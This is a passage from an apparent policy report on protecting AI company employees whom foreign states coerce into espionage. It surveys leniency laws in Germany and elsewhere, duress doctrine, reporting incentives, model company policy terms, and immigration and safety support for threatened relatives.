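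Germany raised the penalties under section 99 in 2026. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung*, published in the official law gazette on 1 April, set them at six months to ten years, or up to five years or a fine in less serious cases. In its 2025 draft, the government cited the growing threat from spying since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and said that the milder range was for unusual cases with little individual guilt. The leniency clause, section 99(3), did not change, but the heavier penalties make it more valuable to anyone who qualifies.

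The German rule has four gaps that would matter to an AI company:

- It doesn't cover treason. Someone who passes a state secret to a foreign power and so creates a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security faces at least a year in prison under section 94. The definition of a state secret doesn't require an official stamp, so it might include the weights of a very capable model.
- It covers only espionage offences. Stealing trade secrets is a separate crime, though German prosecutors usually need a complaint from the injured company, unless they see a special public interest. The employer's promise not to complain is therefore worth more in Germany than in the United States.
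- It may not cover sabotage. Section 99 concerns supplying information or objects. The 2026 law also created section 87a, which punishes people who commit a crime in Germany on a foreign state's orders, and it has no leniency clause.
- Telling the employer isn't enough, because the disclosure must go to an authority. German civil law defines "immediately" as without culpable delay, which probably leaves time to see a lawyer but not for a month of internal inquiry.

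The general criminal law gives some protection to people these gaps leave out. It excuses a person who commits a crime to avert an immediate danger to a relative's life, body or liberty, if there is no other way to avert it. The inclusion of liberty matters because a state is more likely to detain an employee's father than to kill him. Federal prosecutors can also drop a case, with a court's consent, against a spy who came forward and helped to avert a danger to the country. Both protections depend on someone else's judgement, so an employee can't count on them in advance.

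### The 1990 bill

Germany nearly went much further with a bill that the governing parties introduced on 2 September 1990, a month before reunification. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Straffreiheit bei Straftaten des Landesverrats* would have offered amnesty to people who had spied on West Germany for the East. East German residents would generally have received it without conditions. West German residents who had not yet been caught would have had a year from reunification to come forward. People already convicted or facing proceedings would have qualified only if their actual or expected sentence was three years or less.

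The West Germans had to tell an authority everything connected with their offence, including who their handlers were and what dealings they had with them. The drafters wanted to discover and limit the damage, give hidden agents a reason to stop, and keep them from working for another state. A coerced researcher could also end up working for another state, if it blackmailed them over the first betrayal.

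The amnesty would have covered offences related to spying, such as forging identity papers or not paying tax on a spy's wages. It excluded murder, abduction and threats. It also excluded illegal technology exports, because otherwise a smuggler who worked through a spy service would have been better off than an ordinary smuggler. An AI researcher who had passed on controlled technology might therefore still have faced prosecution after confessing to spying.

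The bill never became law. In November 1990 the federal prosecutor general, Alexander von Stahl, still argued for an amnesty, but by March 1991 politicians had lost interest, according to *Zwiegespräch* (1991), a periodical about the legacy of the East German secret police. Heuer and Gysi (1995), members of parliament for the successor to East Germany's ruling party, later proposed a broader bill, which also failed.

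By then the Federal Constitutional Court had given many East Germans the protection proposed in the 1990 bill. In May 1995 it largely barred prosecuting people who had spied only from East German soil. A Federal Court of Justice ruling in the case-law journal HRRS refers to the same bar. West Germans who had spied for the East got no such protection. So Germany never tested whether a one-year deadline would bring hidden spies forward. Such a test would have been only a rough guide to coercion anyway, because the state that might have punished the spies' relatives no longer existed.

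### Similar clauses in other countries

East Germany's criminal code, the *Strafgesetzbuch* (1968), exempted citizens who had helped foreign services while abroad if they came back, turned themselves in, told the full story and had caused no serious harm. The textbook *Strafrecht Besonderer Teil* (1981) explains that, for other crimes against the state, courts could reduce or waive punishment for offenders who turned themselves in and told all they knew, even if the security services already knew it. According to *Strafrecht DDR Besonderer Teil* (1969), this rule grew out of repeated public appeals to spies to turn themselves in.

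Several countries have such clauses today, and they differ mostly in how much the person may have done before reporting.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sections 98 and 99 | Anyone a foreign power pressed into the activity | Stop, and tell an authority immediately | No penalty under these sections |
| Ukraine, article 111 (treason) | Citizens | Do nothing to carry out the task, and report it | No criminal liability |
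| Ukraine, article 114 (espionage) | Foreigners and stateless people | Stop and report, so that the authorities prevent the harm | No criminal liability |
| Russia, article 275 (treason) | Citizens | Report in time to help prevent further damage | No criminal liability |
| China, Counter-Espionage Law, article 55 | People coerced or tricked abroad into working against China | Explain promptly and truthfully, and show remorse | Authorities may decide not to pursue them |

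Ukraine's treason clause protects a citizen who refused but not one who handed over an organisation chart. The German clause would protect both, and it applies regardless of nationality, whereas Ukraine has different rules for citizens and foreigners.

Under China's clause, a person who has returned to China can make a valid report through their employer. An AI company might want a similar rule. The clause gives Chinese citizens a way out of the kind of pressure that China's critics accuse it of putting on others. None of these countries seems to publish how many people use its clause, so the laws are evidence that governments find the idea reasonable, but not that it works.

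### The United States and Britain

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general statute that excuses a spy who acted under pressure and came forward. Economic espionage for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison in the United States, and obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in Britain under the National Security Act 2023.

A coerced employee could plead duress, but courts define it narrowly. American courts generally require an immediate threat of death or serious injury to the defendant or a relative, a well-founded fear that the coercer will carry it out, and no reasonable chance to escape. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a Colombian taxi driver who had smuggled cocaine said traffickers had threatened his wife and small child. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear his defence, partly because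 he believed the traffickers had paid off the police in Bogotá. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that the defendant usually has to prove duress in federal cases.

British courts also require a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant or someone close to them. Once a defendant offers some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it. The House of Lords tightened the rules in 2005. It criticised an older ruling that had excused two young women who lied in court after a gang threatened them. The Lords objected that the women could have sought protection.

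A typical threat to a researcher's family would probably fail these tests. Losing a job, a passport or a business licence isn't death or serious injury. If the state gives the researcher three weeks to copy a file, a court will ask why they didn't call the police. The researcher could truthfully answer that the police in London or San Francisco can't protect a mother in Tehran, but few people would want to risk 14 years in prison on the chance that a jury would agree.

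In practice, a coerced employee depends on prosecutors. Under their code, British prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest, including whether the suspect was coerced. American prosecutors can sign a non-prosecution agreement or limit how they use what a person tells them. An FBI agent can't make a binding promise of immunity. The employee's lawyer can describe the case to prosecutors without naming the client and find out what they would offer. The lawyer should do this before the employee writes anything down for the company, because a prosecutor can demand a written confession from the company's files.

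American self-disclosure policies mostly reward companies. The Justice Department's National Security Division has offered a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement to companies that promptly report their own potentially criminal export-control or sanctions violations and cooperate. Cooperation includes identifying the people involved, so a company could protect itself by naming an employee it had promised to help. In 2024 the department's Criminal Division began a pilot programme for individuals, but it covered crimes such as bribery and fraud, not espionage.

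The Justice Department came closest to an amnesty in early 2021, when officials considered letting academics disclose past foreign funding without fear of prosecution. Republican lawmakers objected, and the department never adopted the plan. In January 2022, White House guidance told research agencies to let scientists correct earlier disclosures and to consider those corrections when deciding penalties. This helped with grants but didn't bind prosecutors. The amnesty plan would also have been too narrow for a coerced insider, because it covered undisclosed funding, not stolen technology.

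### Aviation's no-fault scheme

The most thoroughly measured no-fault scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers and others use to report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, started such a programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and sends each person a dated slip as proof that they reported.

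The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot:

- reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it
- broke the rule inadvertently
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence
- has had no other violation in the past five years

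NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. It says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The total alone doesn't show how much the immunity contributes, because the scheme has offered it from the start and many people report out of concern for safety.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory and brought in reports of many minor events, so the rise overstates the effect of the protection.

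Aviation's no-fault reporting system is a good model for employees who have only been contacted or threatened. It doesn't suit those who have handed something over, because copying a file for a foreign state is deliberate and usually criminal. NASA, which collects the aviation reports, passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached.

Cartels are closer to that situation, because the people who confess have knowingly committed a crime. The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978 to the first company to report a price-fixing conspiracy, but for years it received only about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for companies that met its conditions and came forward before an investigation had begun, and it also protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose to about one a month. Although the department changed several things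 at once and later sought heavier fines, the history suggests that people respond more to guaranteed leniency than to leniency at a prosecutor's discretion.

### The employee's choice

An employee deciding whether to report can compare two expected costs. Reporting costs

*(chance of losing the job × cost of losing it) + (chance of prosecution × its cost) + (chance of harm to relatives × its cost).*

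An employee who stays silent and gives in to the state's demands risks the same kinds of harm, but loses the job and faces prosecution only if someone finds out. Relatives may suffer anyway if the state isn't satisfied.

Suppose that, for the employee, losing a job and perhaps a visa is a loss of 100 units, harm to a relative is a loss of 300, and prosecution is a loss of 400, or 1,000 if the employee gave away something serious. If the employee stays silent, there is a 20% chance of being caught and a 10% chance that a relative is harmed. Reporting raises the relative's risk to 30%. These figures and the chances in the next table are invented.

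| Situation | Chance of losing the job after reporting | With the employer's promise | Chance of prosecution after reporting | With legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, gave nothing | 40% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Gave something minor | 70% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Gave something serious | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

They produce these expected costs:

| Situation | Silence | Reporting, no promises | Reporting, employer's promise | Reporting, employer's promise and legal protection |
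|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, gave nothing | 130 | 138 | **103** | **103** |
| Gave something minor | 130 | 200 | 140 | **108** |
| Gave something serious | 250 | 690 | 690 | **240** |

Bold marks the cases in which an employee is better off reporting than staying silent. For someone who has given nothing, the employer's promise is enough to make reporting the better choice. Someone who has given something minor also needs legal protection. The promise makes no difference to someone who has given something serious, because they would lose their job anyway.

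Neither promise changes the risk to relatives, which accounts for 90 units of the expected loss from reporting in every case. If the company's help for the family cut that risk from 30% to 20%, the expected loss would fall by 30 units. A person who had handed over something minor would then report with only the employer's promise, at an expected loss of 110 units. A company that can't change the criminal law may therefore get more reports by helping families.

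Better monitoring also raises the expected loss from staying silent. If the chance of being caught doubles to 40%, someone who handed over something minor can expect to lose 230 by staying silent, so reporting is better for them even without a promise of protection. Someone who handed over something serious can expect to lose 470 by staying silent but 690 by reporting without protection, so they still need a legal way out.

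Frightened people don't make calculations like these, and they may give much more weight to a parent's safety than to anything that happens to them. They will also discount a promise they don't trust. The model is useful mainly for showing which promise affects which fear.

### False excuses

A thief could falsely claim that a foreign state threatened him. This would be a serious problem if protection depended on proving a threat, because proof is often hard to get.

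The company can avoid most of the problem by not requiring proof of coercion from employees who handed over nothing or something minor. If protection depends on stopping, giving up any payment and disclosing everything, an employee gains nothing by inventing a threat. The company will forgive a few people who acted for money, but it will learn who paid them.

Coercion matters more when someone gave away something serious, because prosecutors will ask about it. Investigators can compare the person's account with messages, travel, bank records and file transfer times. Anyone who first mentions a threat after the company confronts them shouldn't get automatic protection, but the company should still investigate the claim because it may be true.

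### Late confession

Amnesty can also make employees more willing to give in the first time. In the example, a threatened employee who reports at once faces a loss of 103, and one who hands over something minor and then reports faces a loss of 108. Suppose the hand-over placates the state a little and cuts the risk to relatives from 30% to 25%. The second employee's loss then falls to 93, so the amnesty has made handing something over first the better choice.

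The remedy is for employees who hand something over to still lose something, but less than they would by staying silent. If they must work without sensitive access for a year, and this is a loss of 20 units, then delivering before reporting leads to a loss of 113 units, and reporting at once is again the better choice.

If a strict deadline ended protection after ten days, someone still too frightened to report on the tenth day would lose that incentive to report on the eleventh. Protection should therefore shrink with delay but never disappear. German law takes roughly this approach. A person under pressure who discloses immediately goes unpunished, and a court can still be lenient with one who discloses later.

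The 1990 bill avoided rewarding future spies by covering only acts before reunification. A company could similarly offer a single amnesty for past conduct when it introduces its policy. If it repeats the offer every few years, staff will learn to wait for the next one.

### Willing spies

Anthony Blunt is the best-known example of a willing spy who benefited from immunity. Blunt, an art historian who worked for MI5 during the Second World War, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. He denied it in 11 interviews after 1951, but confessed in 1964 after the British authorities offered him immunity from prosecution. He remained in charge of the Queen's pictures until 1972, and the public learned of his spying only in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher told Parliament.

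Blunt's deal may have been reasonable, because the authorities lacked evidence they could use in court. But he was already under suspicion when he confessed, and some MI5 officers doubted that he had told them everything. A company can set stricter terms by requiring disclosure before the person knows of an investigation, withdrawing protection for deliberate omissions, and checking the account against its logs.

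A company can grant amnesty from punishment without restoring access. A spy who makes a false confession to learn how the company responds will lose access to the weights while the company checks the story, and the state that sent the spy will lose a source. The company should share details of its investigation with people who report coercion only when they need to know them.

### Model terms for a company policy

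A company's lawyers would have to adapt these terms to local law, and staff should have them in their contracts.

1. **Who is covered.** The policy covers all employees and contractors, whatever their nationality or visa, and threats against anyone they care about.
2. **Contact or threat.** The company will not dismiss, demote, underpay or stop sponsoring anyone because they reported an approach or threat, even if they reported it late.
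3. **Pause in access.** Everyone who reports a threat or a hand-over loses sensitive access while the company checks its systems. They keep full pay, and the pause does not imply guilt.
4. **Something minor.** The company will not dismiss or sue a person who gave away something on its published list of minor items, and will not press for prosecution. The person must have stopped, reported before learning of any investigation, given up any payment and told the whole story. They will work without sensitive access for up to a year.
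5. **Something serious.** The company does not promise to keep the person's job. It will continue their pay and visa sponsorship for at least six months, as far as the law allows, and tell prosecutors in writing about the threat and the person's cooperation.
6. **Delay.** A late report reduces the protection under terms 4 and 5 but never ends it. The company will publish the scale.
7. **A lawyer first.** The company will pay for an independent lawyer, whose client is the employee, before asking whether the employee handed anything over. It will not ask for a written confession. Where the law protects only people who tell the authorities quickly, the lawyer will arrange this at once.
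8. **What the company cannot promise.** It cannot grant immunity from prosecution, decide visa cases or hide a crime. It will make the reports that the law requires and, where the law allows, tell the employee first.
9. **Losing protection.** A person loses protection by knowingly lying, hiding something important or continuing to help the foreign state. They have 14 days to correct a first account, since people leave things out when they are afraid. A panel that includes an outsider decides, and the employee can appeal.
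10. **Changes.** The company may change the policy for future reports, but anyone who has already reported keeps the terms that applied on that day.

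## Protecting the employee and relatives abroad after a report

Even if an employer promises leniency to an employee who reports a threat, the threat continues after the report, because the foreign state can still reach the relatives and expects an answer to its demand. The company should write most of its plan for this period before anyone reports a threat.

| When | Main tasks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
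| First day | Check that the employee is safe, find them a separate lawyer, save the evidence, pause sensitive access | The person who took the report, though the employee chooses the lawyer |
| First week | Arrange leave or other work, decide whether to go to the authorities, agree how to talk to the family | Mostly the employee, on the lawyer's advice |
| First months | Secure the right to stay, move relatives who can and want to leave, arrange counselling, restore access | Officials for visas, the relatives for themselves, the company for access |

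### The first day

The person who takes the report should first ask where the employee is, whether anyone has followed them and when the state expects an answer. If the coercer may know the employee's address, a hotel room in the company's name is a cheap precaution. Any deadline determines how long the company has to work out what the employee will say next.

The employee needs a lawyer before the company's investigators ask detailed questions. Professional rules in most American states let a company pay for an employee's lawyer only if the employee agrees, the company doesn't interfere and the lawyer keeps the employee's confidences. The company can retain several firms in advance and agree that their invoices won't name clients. A firm that earns much of its income from the company is a poor choice because it has a reason to please the company. The employee may need one lawyer for criminal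 law and another for immigration.

The employee should photograph any threatening messages with a second device and leave the originals where they are. If the state might be able to read the phone, the employee can use a new one to talk to the lawyer and keep using the old one for everyday things, since a phone that suddenly goes quiet could alert the coercer. The lawyer, not the security team, should arrange for a specialist to copy a personal phone.

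Nobody at the company should reply to the coercer, threaten to expose them or complain to their embassy. Blocking the number is also a kind of reply. The company shouldn't send doctored files either, because the state might notice and punish the family, and prosecutors might later struggle to tell a fake delivery from a real one. If the FBI proposes a deception of its own, the employee should discuss it with the lawyer and be free to refuse.

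### The first week

Some employees will want time off, while others will find it easier to keep working on something less sensitive. Leave has to be paid, and the immigration lawyer should check any change of duties before it happens, because unpaid leave or new duties can affect a sponsored worker's visa.

"Full pay" also needs a definition. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an employee's shares stop vesting during leave, their pay falls by about half, which will feel like a punishment even if the company calls it something else.

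The manager needs to know only that the employee is on approved leave. If the company already grants access per task, colleagues will be used to seeing permissions lapse and won't read much into it when the employee's do.

If the employee decides to contact the authorities, the lawyer should make the first call. The lawyer can ask who will see the employee's name, whether the agency will share it with other governments, and whether agents will try to contact the family. Some visas for victims and informants require a law enforcement agency's support, so an employee who chooses not to involve the police may be unable to get them.

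### Talking to relatives

A phone call home can put relatives in danger. Shohret Hoshur reported on China's Xinjiang region for the Uyghur Service of Radio Free Asia (RFA), a broadcaster funded by the US government. In 2014, Chinese authorities jailed his three brothers after a phone call with him about the sentencing of one of them, according to *World responds to jailings of RFA Uyghur Service reporter’s brothers* (2015) by BBG, the US agency that oversaw RFA.

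It is usually safest for the employee to keep calling family as often as before, on the same app, and to talk about ordinary things. Switching to an encrypted app could attract attention. Anything sensitive can wait until a relative travels abroad. A relative in a third country can sometimes pass on news, as one in Sweden did for Eset Sulaiman, another RFA reporter, after he lost contact with his family in 2017.

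Relatives probably shouldn't know about the report, since officials may question them, but not knowing protects them only partly. Relatives of Sulaiman and his colleague Jilil Kashgary told the authorities they knew nothing about the reporters' work, but the authorities still detained members of both families, according to Radio Free Asia's *The Families Left Behind*.

A relative may also pass on the state's demands. In 2010 the brother of Mamatjan Juma, a Radio Free Asia editor, began phoning him to say that local officials had a good job for him in Xinjiang. Later the brother threatened to cut ties unless Juma returned. Juma thought the authorities had probably coerced his brother, whom they detained in 2017. An employee who gets a call like this shouldn't travel, argue or blame the relative.

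Relatives bear much of the risk, so they should have a say in whether to leave or go public. Asking them after a threat may be too dangerous. Staff with family in countries that use such threats could discuss this with them in person beforehand, and a defensive briefing is a good place to suggest it.

### The first months

An employee who moved out of their home on the first day may be able to return after a few weeks if nobody has followed them. Otherwise the company can help them find a new address and keep it out of staff directories.

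The counsellor should not report to the company and should preferably speak the employee's first language. An employee whose father is in custody may believe their report caused it, and may want to contact the coercer again to put things right. The counsellor can help with the guilt, and the lawyer can explain the consequences of giving in.

After a report, the state may still be able to threaten the employee's relatives, so a company that waits for the danger to pass before restoring the employee's access may never restore it. If it does this to everyone with relatives under threat, it will keep people from certain countries out of sensitive work, even without a nationality rule.

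It would be better to set a date, such as 90 days after the report, when access starts to return in stages unless a specific problem remains. Work that already requires a second person's approval can come first. The employee might also prefer to stay on a less sensitive project, because the state has less reason to threaten someone who can't give it anything. The company should agree to that without cutting their pay.

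### Keeping the right to stay

An employer can offer a sponsored worker continued sponsorship or a transfer abroad, but it can't grant a visa. The main routes for someone who might lose their status are below. The numbers mostly date from 2025, and governments have been changing the rules quickly, so a lawyer needs to check each one.

| Country | Route | Depends on | Time or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
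| US | H-1B with a new employer | New employer, then the state | The new employer normally has to file within 60 days of the old job ending |
| US | Green card for extraordinary ability | The state | First decision in 15 working days for an extra fee, then a queue of about three years for people born in China |
| US | Asylum | The state | Over a million applications waiting at the immigration service, and more in the courts |
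| US | S visa for informants | A law enforcement agency, which has to request it | 200 a year for criminal cases |
| UK | Skilled Worker visa with a new employer | New employer, then the state | Normally 60 days to apply |
| UK | Global Talent visa | An endorsing body, then the state | A few months |
| UK | Asylum | The state | About 81,000 people waiting for a first decision in September 2025 |
| Canada | Work permit for specialised technology staff | Employer, then the state | Two weeks is the target |
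| Canada | Permanent residence for skilled workers | The state | About six months after an invitation to apply |

The green card for extraordinary ability suits many senior AI researchers, who can apply without their employer, but the wait depends on their country of birth. In late 2025, applicants born in most countries had no wait, while those born in China or India had waited about three years or more. The researchers whose families China can most easily threaten are therefore among those who wait longest for a status that doesn't depend on their job.

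Asylum law does not suit coerced researchers well. American, British and Canadian law all require a fear of persecution for reasons such as religion, nationality or political opinion, but a state that wants model weights is threatening the researcher because of their job. A lawyer could argue that the state would treat refusal as disloyalty and punish it as a political opinion, but that argument is unusual and might fail. The United States also generally requires people to apply within a year of arriving, and in December 2025 its immigration service suspended decisions on all the asylum applications it handles.

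The U visa is for victims of certain crimes in the United States, including extortion and blackmail. Applicants need a certificate from the police or a similar agency. Congress limited the visa to 10,000 victims a year, and well over 200,000 are waiting, so a new applicant could wait more than 20 years, though some can work in the meantime.

Ganz and Koch propose that whistleblowers at AI companies receive temporary permission to stay in the United States if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place. A law could extend the same protection to people who report foreign threats, though a veiled threat made to a relative abroad may be hard to substantiate.

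### Bringing relatives over

A spouse and young children can usually come with a sponsored worker. Parents and siblings, whom states often threaten, have far fewer options.

| Relative | US | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse and young children | Can join an H-1B worker | Can join a Skilled Worker or Global Talent visa holder | Can usually join a skilled worker |
| Parents | Only after the employee becomes a citizen | Only if they need long-term care that they can't get at home, and the employee has settled status | Long visits once the employee is a permanent resident; few places to settle |
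| Brothers and sisters | After the employee becomes a citizen, then a queue of about 17 years | No general family route | No general family route |

In the United States, a permanent resident normally waits five years to apply for citizenship, and bringing over a parent then takes a year or more. An employee who got a green card today might bring their mother to live with them in six or seven years. For an H-1B worker born in China who is only now applying for a green card, it would take about ten years.

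Canada can be much faster. An employer with a Canadian office can move the employee there within months. After a year of work, the employee would have a good chance of permanent residence. Their parents could then apply for a super visa, which allows stays of up to five years at a time but doesn't let them work. The whole process might take about two years. Permanent residence is harder for parents to get, and in 2025 the government planned to accept only 10,000 applications.

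The United States has two small immigration routes that can cover parents more quickly, but both are for people the government values as sources. The S visa can include an informant's parents and adult children. A separate law lets the head of the CIA, with the agreement of the Attorney General and immigration officials, bring in up to 100 people a year for national security reasons, including immediate family. A company can't apply for either, but the employee's lawyer can ask the investigators whether they would apply.

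Relatives can use visitor visas as a stopgap, but those who say they are coming for a holiday when they intend to stay are making a false statement, which can bar them from returning. Host countries can also refuse relatives because of their nationality, whatever the company does. The United States has barred most Iranians from new visas since June 2025, so a researcher with parents in Tehran may have to look for another country that will admit them.

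Someone in immediate danger may need to leave first and sort out a visa later. Chinese citizens can enter Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand for short stays without a visa, but some governments send people back. Thailand deported 40 Uyghurs to China in February 2025.

### Relatives who cannot leave

Some relatives will be unable to leave because they are in custody, have no passport or are too ill to travel. Others will refuse to leave their homes, jobs or parents. Moving some relatives abroad may still leave many others for the state to threaten. For example, authorities detained 24 relatives of the RFA reporter Gulchehra Hoja.

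China has also been tightening travel controls on people in its own AI industry. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, even for short trips. According to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the story, this is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone under restrictions. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg's sources said the authorities planned to add more people over time, and two of them said officials had already told several specialists to get approval for family trips.

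The Russian technology site SecurityLab points out that the published rules don't set out this family requirement. A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules such as export controls in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that the authorities can't impose this ban just because of someone's occupation or employer. The authorities must also give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, except in national security or criminal matters. A family that is told informally to get approval may receive no written decision and so have nothing to challenge.

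These approvals apply to families of people who work in China. The reports don't suggest that the parents of researchers at American companies need them. But a researcher in San Francisco could have a sister married to an executive at a Chinese chipmaker, and officials have shown they can add relatives to the list without publishing a rule.

The same regulation makes visits home riskier. Someone who commits an offence abroad that harms China's national security or interests can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after returning. According to a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, central government departments can impose the ban, and so can the person's provincial government once diplomats abroad have verified the case. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore,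 who said that such activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He also pointed to Min Zin, a US citizen and political analyst whom Chinese authorities took into custody in June. China says Min Zin is suspected of breaking its laws. An employee who has spoken to the FBI should therefore take legal advice before visiting China, even with a foreign passport.

When relatives can't leave, the company can try to give the state less reason to threaten them. The employee can move to work of no use to the state and, in time, mention the move on an ordinary call home. This works best if staff change projects often, since an abrupt move could reveal that the employee made a report. The company can also pay for a local lawyer if the family wants one. Sending the family money is riskier, because officials may treat it as foreign funding.

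The detentions of RFA reporters' relatives are among the best-documented cases of a state punishing families for what someone does abroad. Hoshur and Lipes report in *Brothers of RFA Journalist Confirmed Detained by Xinjiang Authorities* that the authorities had detained more than 50 relatives of Uyghur Service staff. Hoja's mother said that officials gave her daughter's job as the reason for detaining Hoja's brother.

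These cases show that a state can detain dozens of one person's relatives, and that an employer in Washington can do little to stop it. They don't show how often this would happen to an AI researcher who reported a threat. Chinese authorities were detaining as many as a million Uyghurs in those years, so they might have taken some of these relatives anyway. The reporters also criticised the government publicly, whereas a researcher's report to an employer can stay secret. And China wanted the reporters to stop working, while a state that wants AI secrets needs the researcher to keep their job, which gives it some reason not to carry out the threat too soon.

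### Handling a case quietly or publicly

If the relatives are free and the state is only hinting, quiet handling is better. Publicity would reveal to the state that the employee has reported, and it can't be undone. The lawyer can use the time to prepare names, dates and documents in case someone is detained.

The best statistical evidence on publicity after an arrest is in *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021), a study of political prisoners in China from 1994 to 2017. Attention from The New York Times, Amnesty International or the US State Department before sentencing made early release about 70% more likely, which would raise a 10% chance to 17%. Attention after sentencing had no effect, and may have made things worse.

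He suggests that local officials make many arrests, so the central government has little at stake at first. After sentencing, releasing the prisoner could look like giving in to foreigners. Under Chinese law the police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors approve a formal arrest, so a family may have only a few weeks in which publicity is most likely to help.

The finding is only a rough guide for a researcher's family. Campaigners and newspapers choose which prisoners to publicise, and may choose those with better prospects. International pressure also worked less well between 2008 and 2014 than it had before, according to a summary of the study by The World (2022). A researcher's father is no threat to the government, which could make it more willing to release him. But if an intelligence service is holding him to get model weights, he may be more valuable to the state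 than an ordinary protester.

The case of Hoshur's brothers shows the promise and the limits of publicity. RFA briefed the Committee to Protect Journalists, which wrote about the case in January 2015, and The Washington Post and the main news agencies then covered it. Two of the three brothers left prison that December after protests from the US government, but the third, whom a court had sentenced to five years, was not released with them. In September 2017 the authorities detained the two again, and officials told relatives this was "because they were former detainees".

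Hoja also went public on Facebook in 2018. Taipei Times (2018) reported that this was rare because many Uyghurs abroad were afraid to speak openly. Her mother had already come home after nine days for medical reasons, while other relatives remained missing.

Public and private pressure can also work together. Liu Xia, the widow of the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo, spent years under house arrest in Beijing before China let her fly to Germany in July 2018. German diplomats had pressed her case privately while writers and publishers in Berlin campaigned in public, according to the South China Morning Post's *The quiet diplomats*. Amnesty International (2018) argued that the public campaign had made the private diplomacy possible, though it had an interest in that conclusion because it was one of the campaigners.

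Some independent evidence supports the idea. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein studied an American campaign to free 20 female political prisoners and found that the women it featured were more likely to be released than comparable prisoners. They found that the publicity had broken a deadlock among American officials, who then made private offers to the foreign governments. They found little sign that it had shamed those governments. A large AI company can probably get officials' attention privately, so it may be able to get much of this benefit without publicity, though a start-up might need it.

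After sentencing, private casework is usually the better choice. According to Dui Hua, an organisation later founded by the campaigner John Kamm, China released the journalist Xi Yang in January 1997, more than eight years before the end of his sentence, after private talks with Kamm and American officials. We can't tell from one success how often such talks fail.

The employee and, if possible, the relatives should decide whether to go public. The company shouldn't use a confidentiality agreement to stop an employee from talking about a threat to their family, or name the employee to look tough on foreign spies.

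### Help from outside the company

Rights organisations know how particular governments treat detainees and which officials respond to letters. Dui Hua raises individual cases with Chinese officials, and the Committee to Protect Journalists publicises reporters' cases. Other organisations give emergency grants or find university posts for academics at risk. Most of this help is for activists, journalists and scholars, so an engineer who refused to steal a model may not qualify. A company could fund one of these groups to take such cases, and name an employee only when one needs help.

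The AI Whistleblower Initiative lists lawyers who advise insiders at AI companies, often for free, and offers grants for legal defence, according to Ganz and Koch. These services are for whistleblowers, but a lawyer on the list may know where to refer someone threatened by a state.

The FBI takes reports of transnational repression online and by phone, and its victim specialists can help with safety planning and referrals to local services. British police can warn someone of a serious threat to their life and advise them on security. Neither the FBI nor British police can protect relatives abroad. Diplomats can ask about a detained relative, but a foreign government can refuse to discuss its own citizens. The United States can deny visas to officials who harass dissidents or their families, and in 2021 it announced that it had done so to 76 Saudis. An AI researcher isn't a dissident in the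 usual sense, so the visa policy might need to change to cover officials who threaten a researcher's parents.

Insurance probably covers little of this protection. The closest product, kidnap-and-ransom insurance, typically pays for crisis consultants and reimburses ransom or extortion payments. Some policies also cover an employee's wrongful detention by a government. But an insurer may not treat a demand for files as a ransom demand, and policies commonly exclude arrests for alleged crimes under local law. They may also exclude relatives who don't live with the employee, and evacuation cover often excludes people in their own country. A company should ask its insurer about each of these points in writing, using a hypothetical case. Its health insurance may pay for the employee's counselling.

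### What one case might cost

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco reports a threat against her parents. She moves to the company's Toronto office, and her parents, who are free to leave their country, later join her on super visas. The company supports them for two years because they can't work. All the figures are assumptions except her pay, the Anthropic median that Ganz and Koch cite.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
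|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | 60 hours at $800 | $48,000 |
| Immigration lawyers and fees | Three people | $40,000 |
| Paid leave | Three months at $557,000 a year | $139,000 |
| Temporary housing and security advice | Three months at $8,000, plus $40,000 | $64,000 |
| Counselling | Three people, 40 sessions each at $250 | $30,000 |
| Parents' travel and moving costs | | $15,000 |
| Parents' rent | 24 months at $3,000 | $72,000 |
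| Parents' living costs and health insurance | 24 months at $3,000 | $72,000 |
| Tax on the help for her parents | She pays tax at 50%, and the company covers it | $159,000 |
| Total | | $639,000 |

Tax authorities would probably count the company's payments for the parents' rent and living costs as the engineer's income, so the company would have to pay twice as much to leave her with enough to cover them. Each further year of support would cost $144,000, so the company should say at the start when the support will end.

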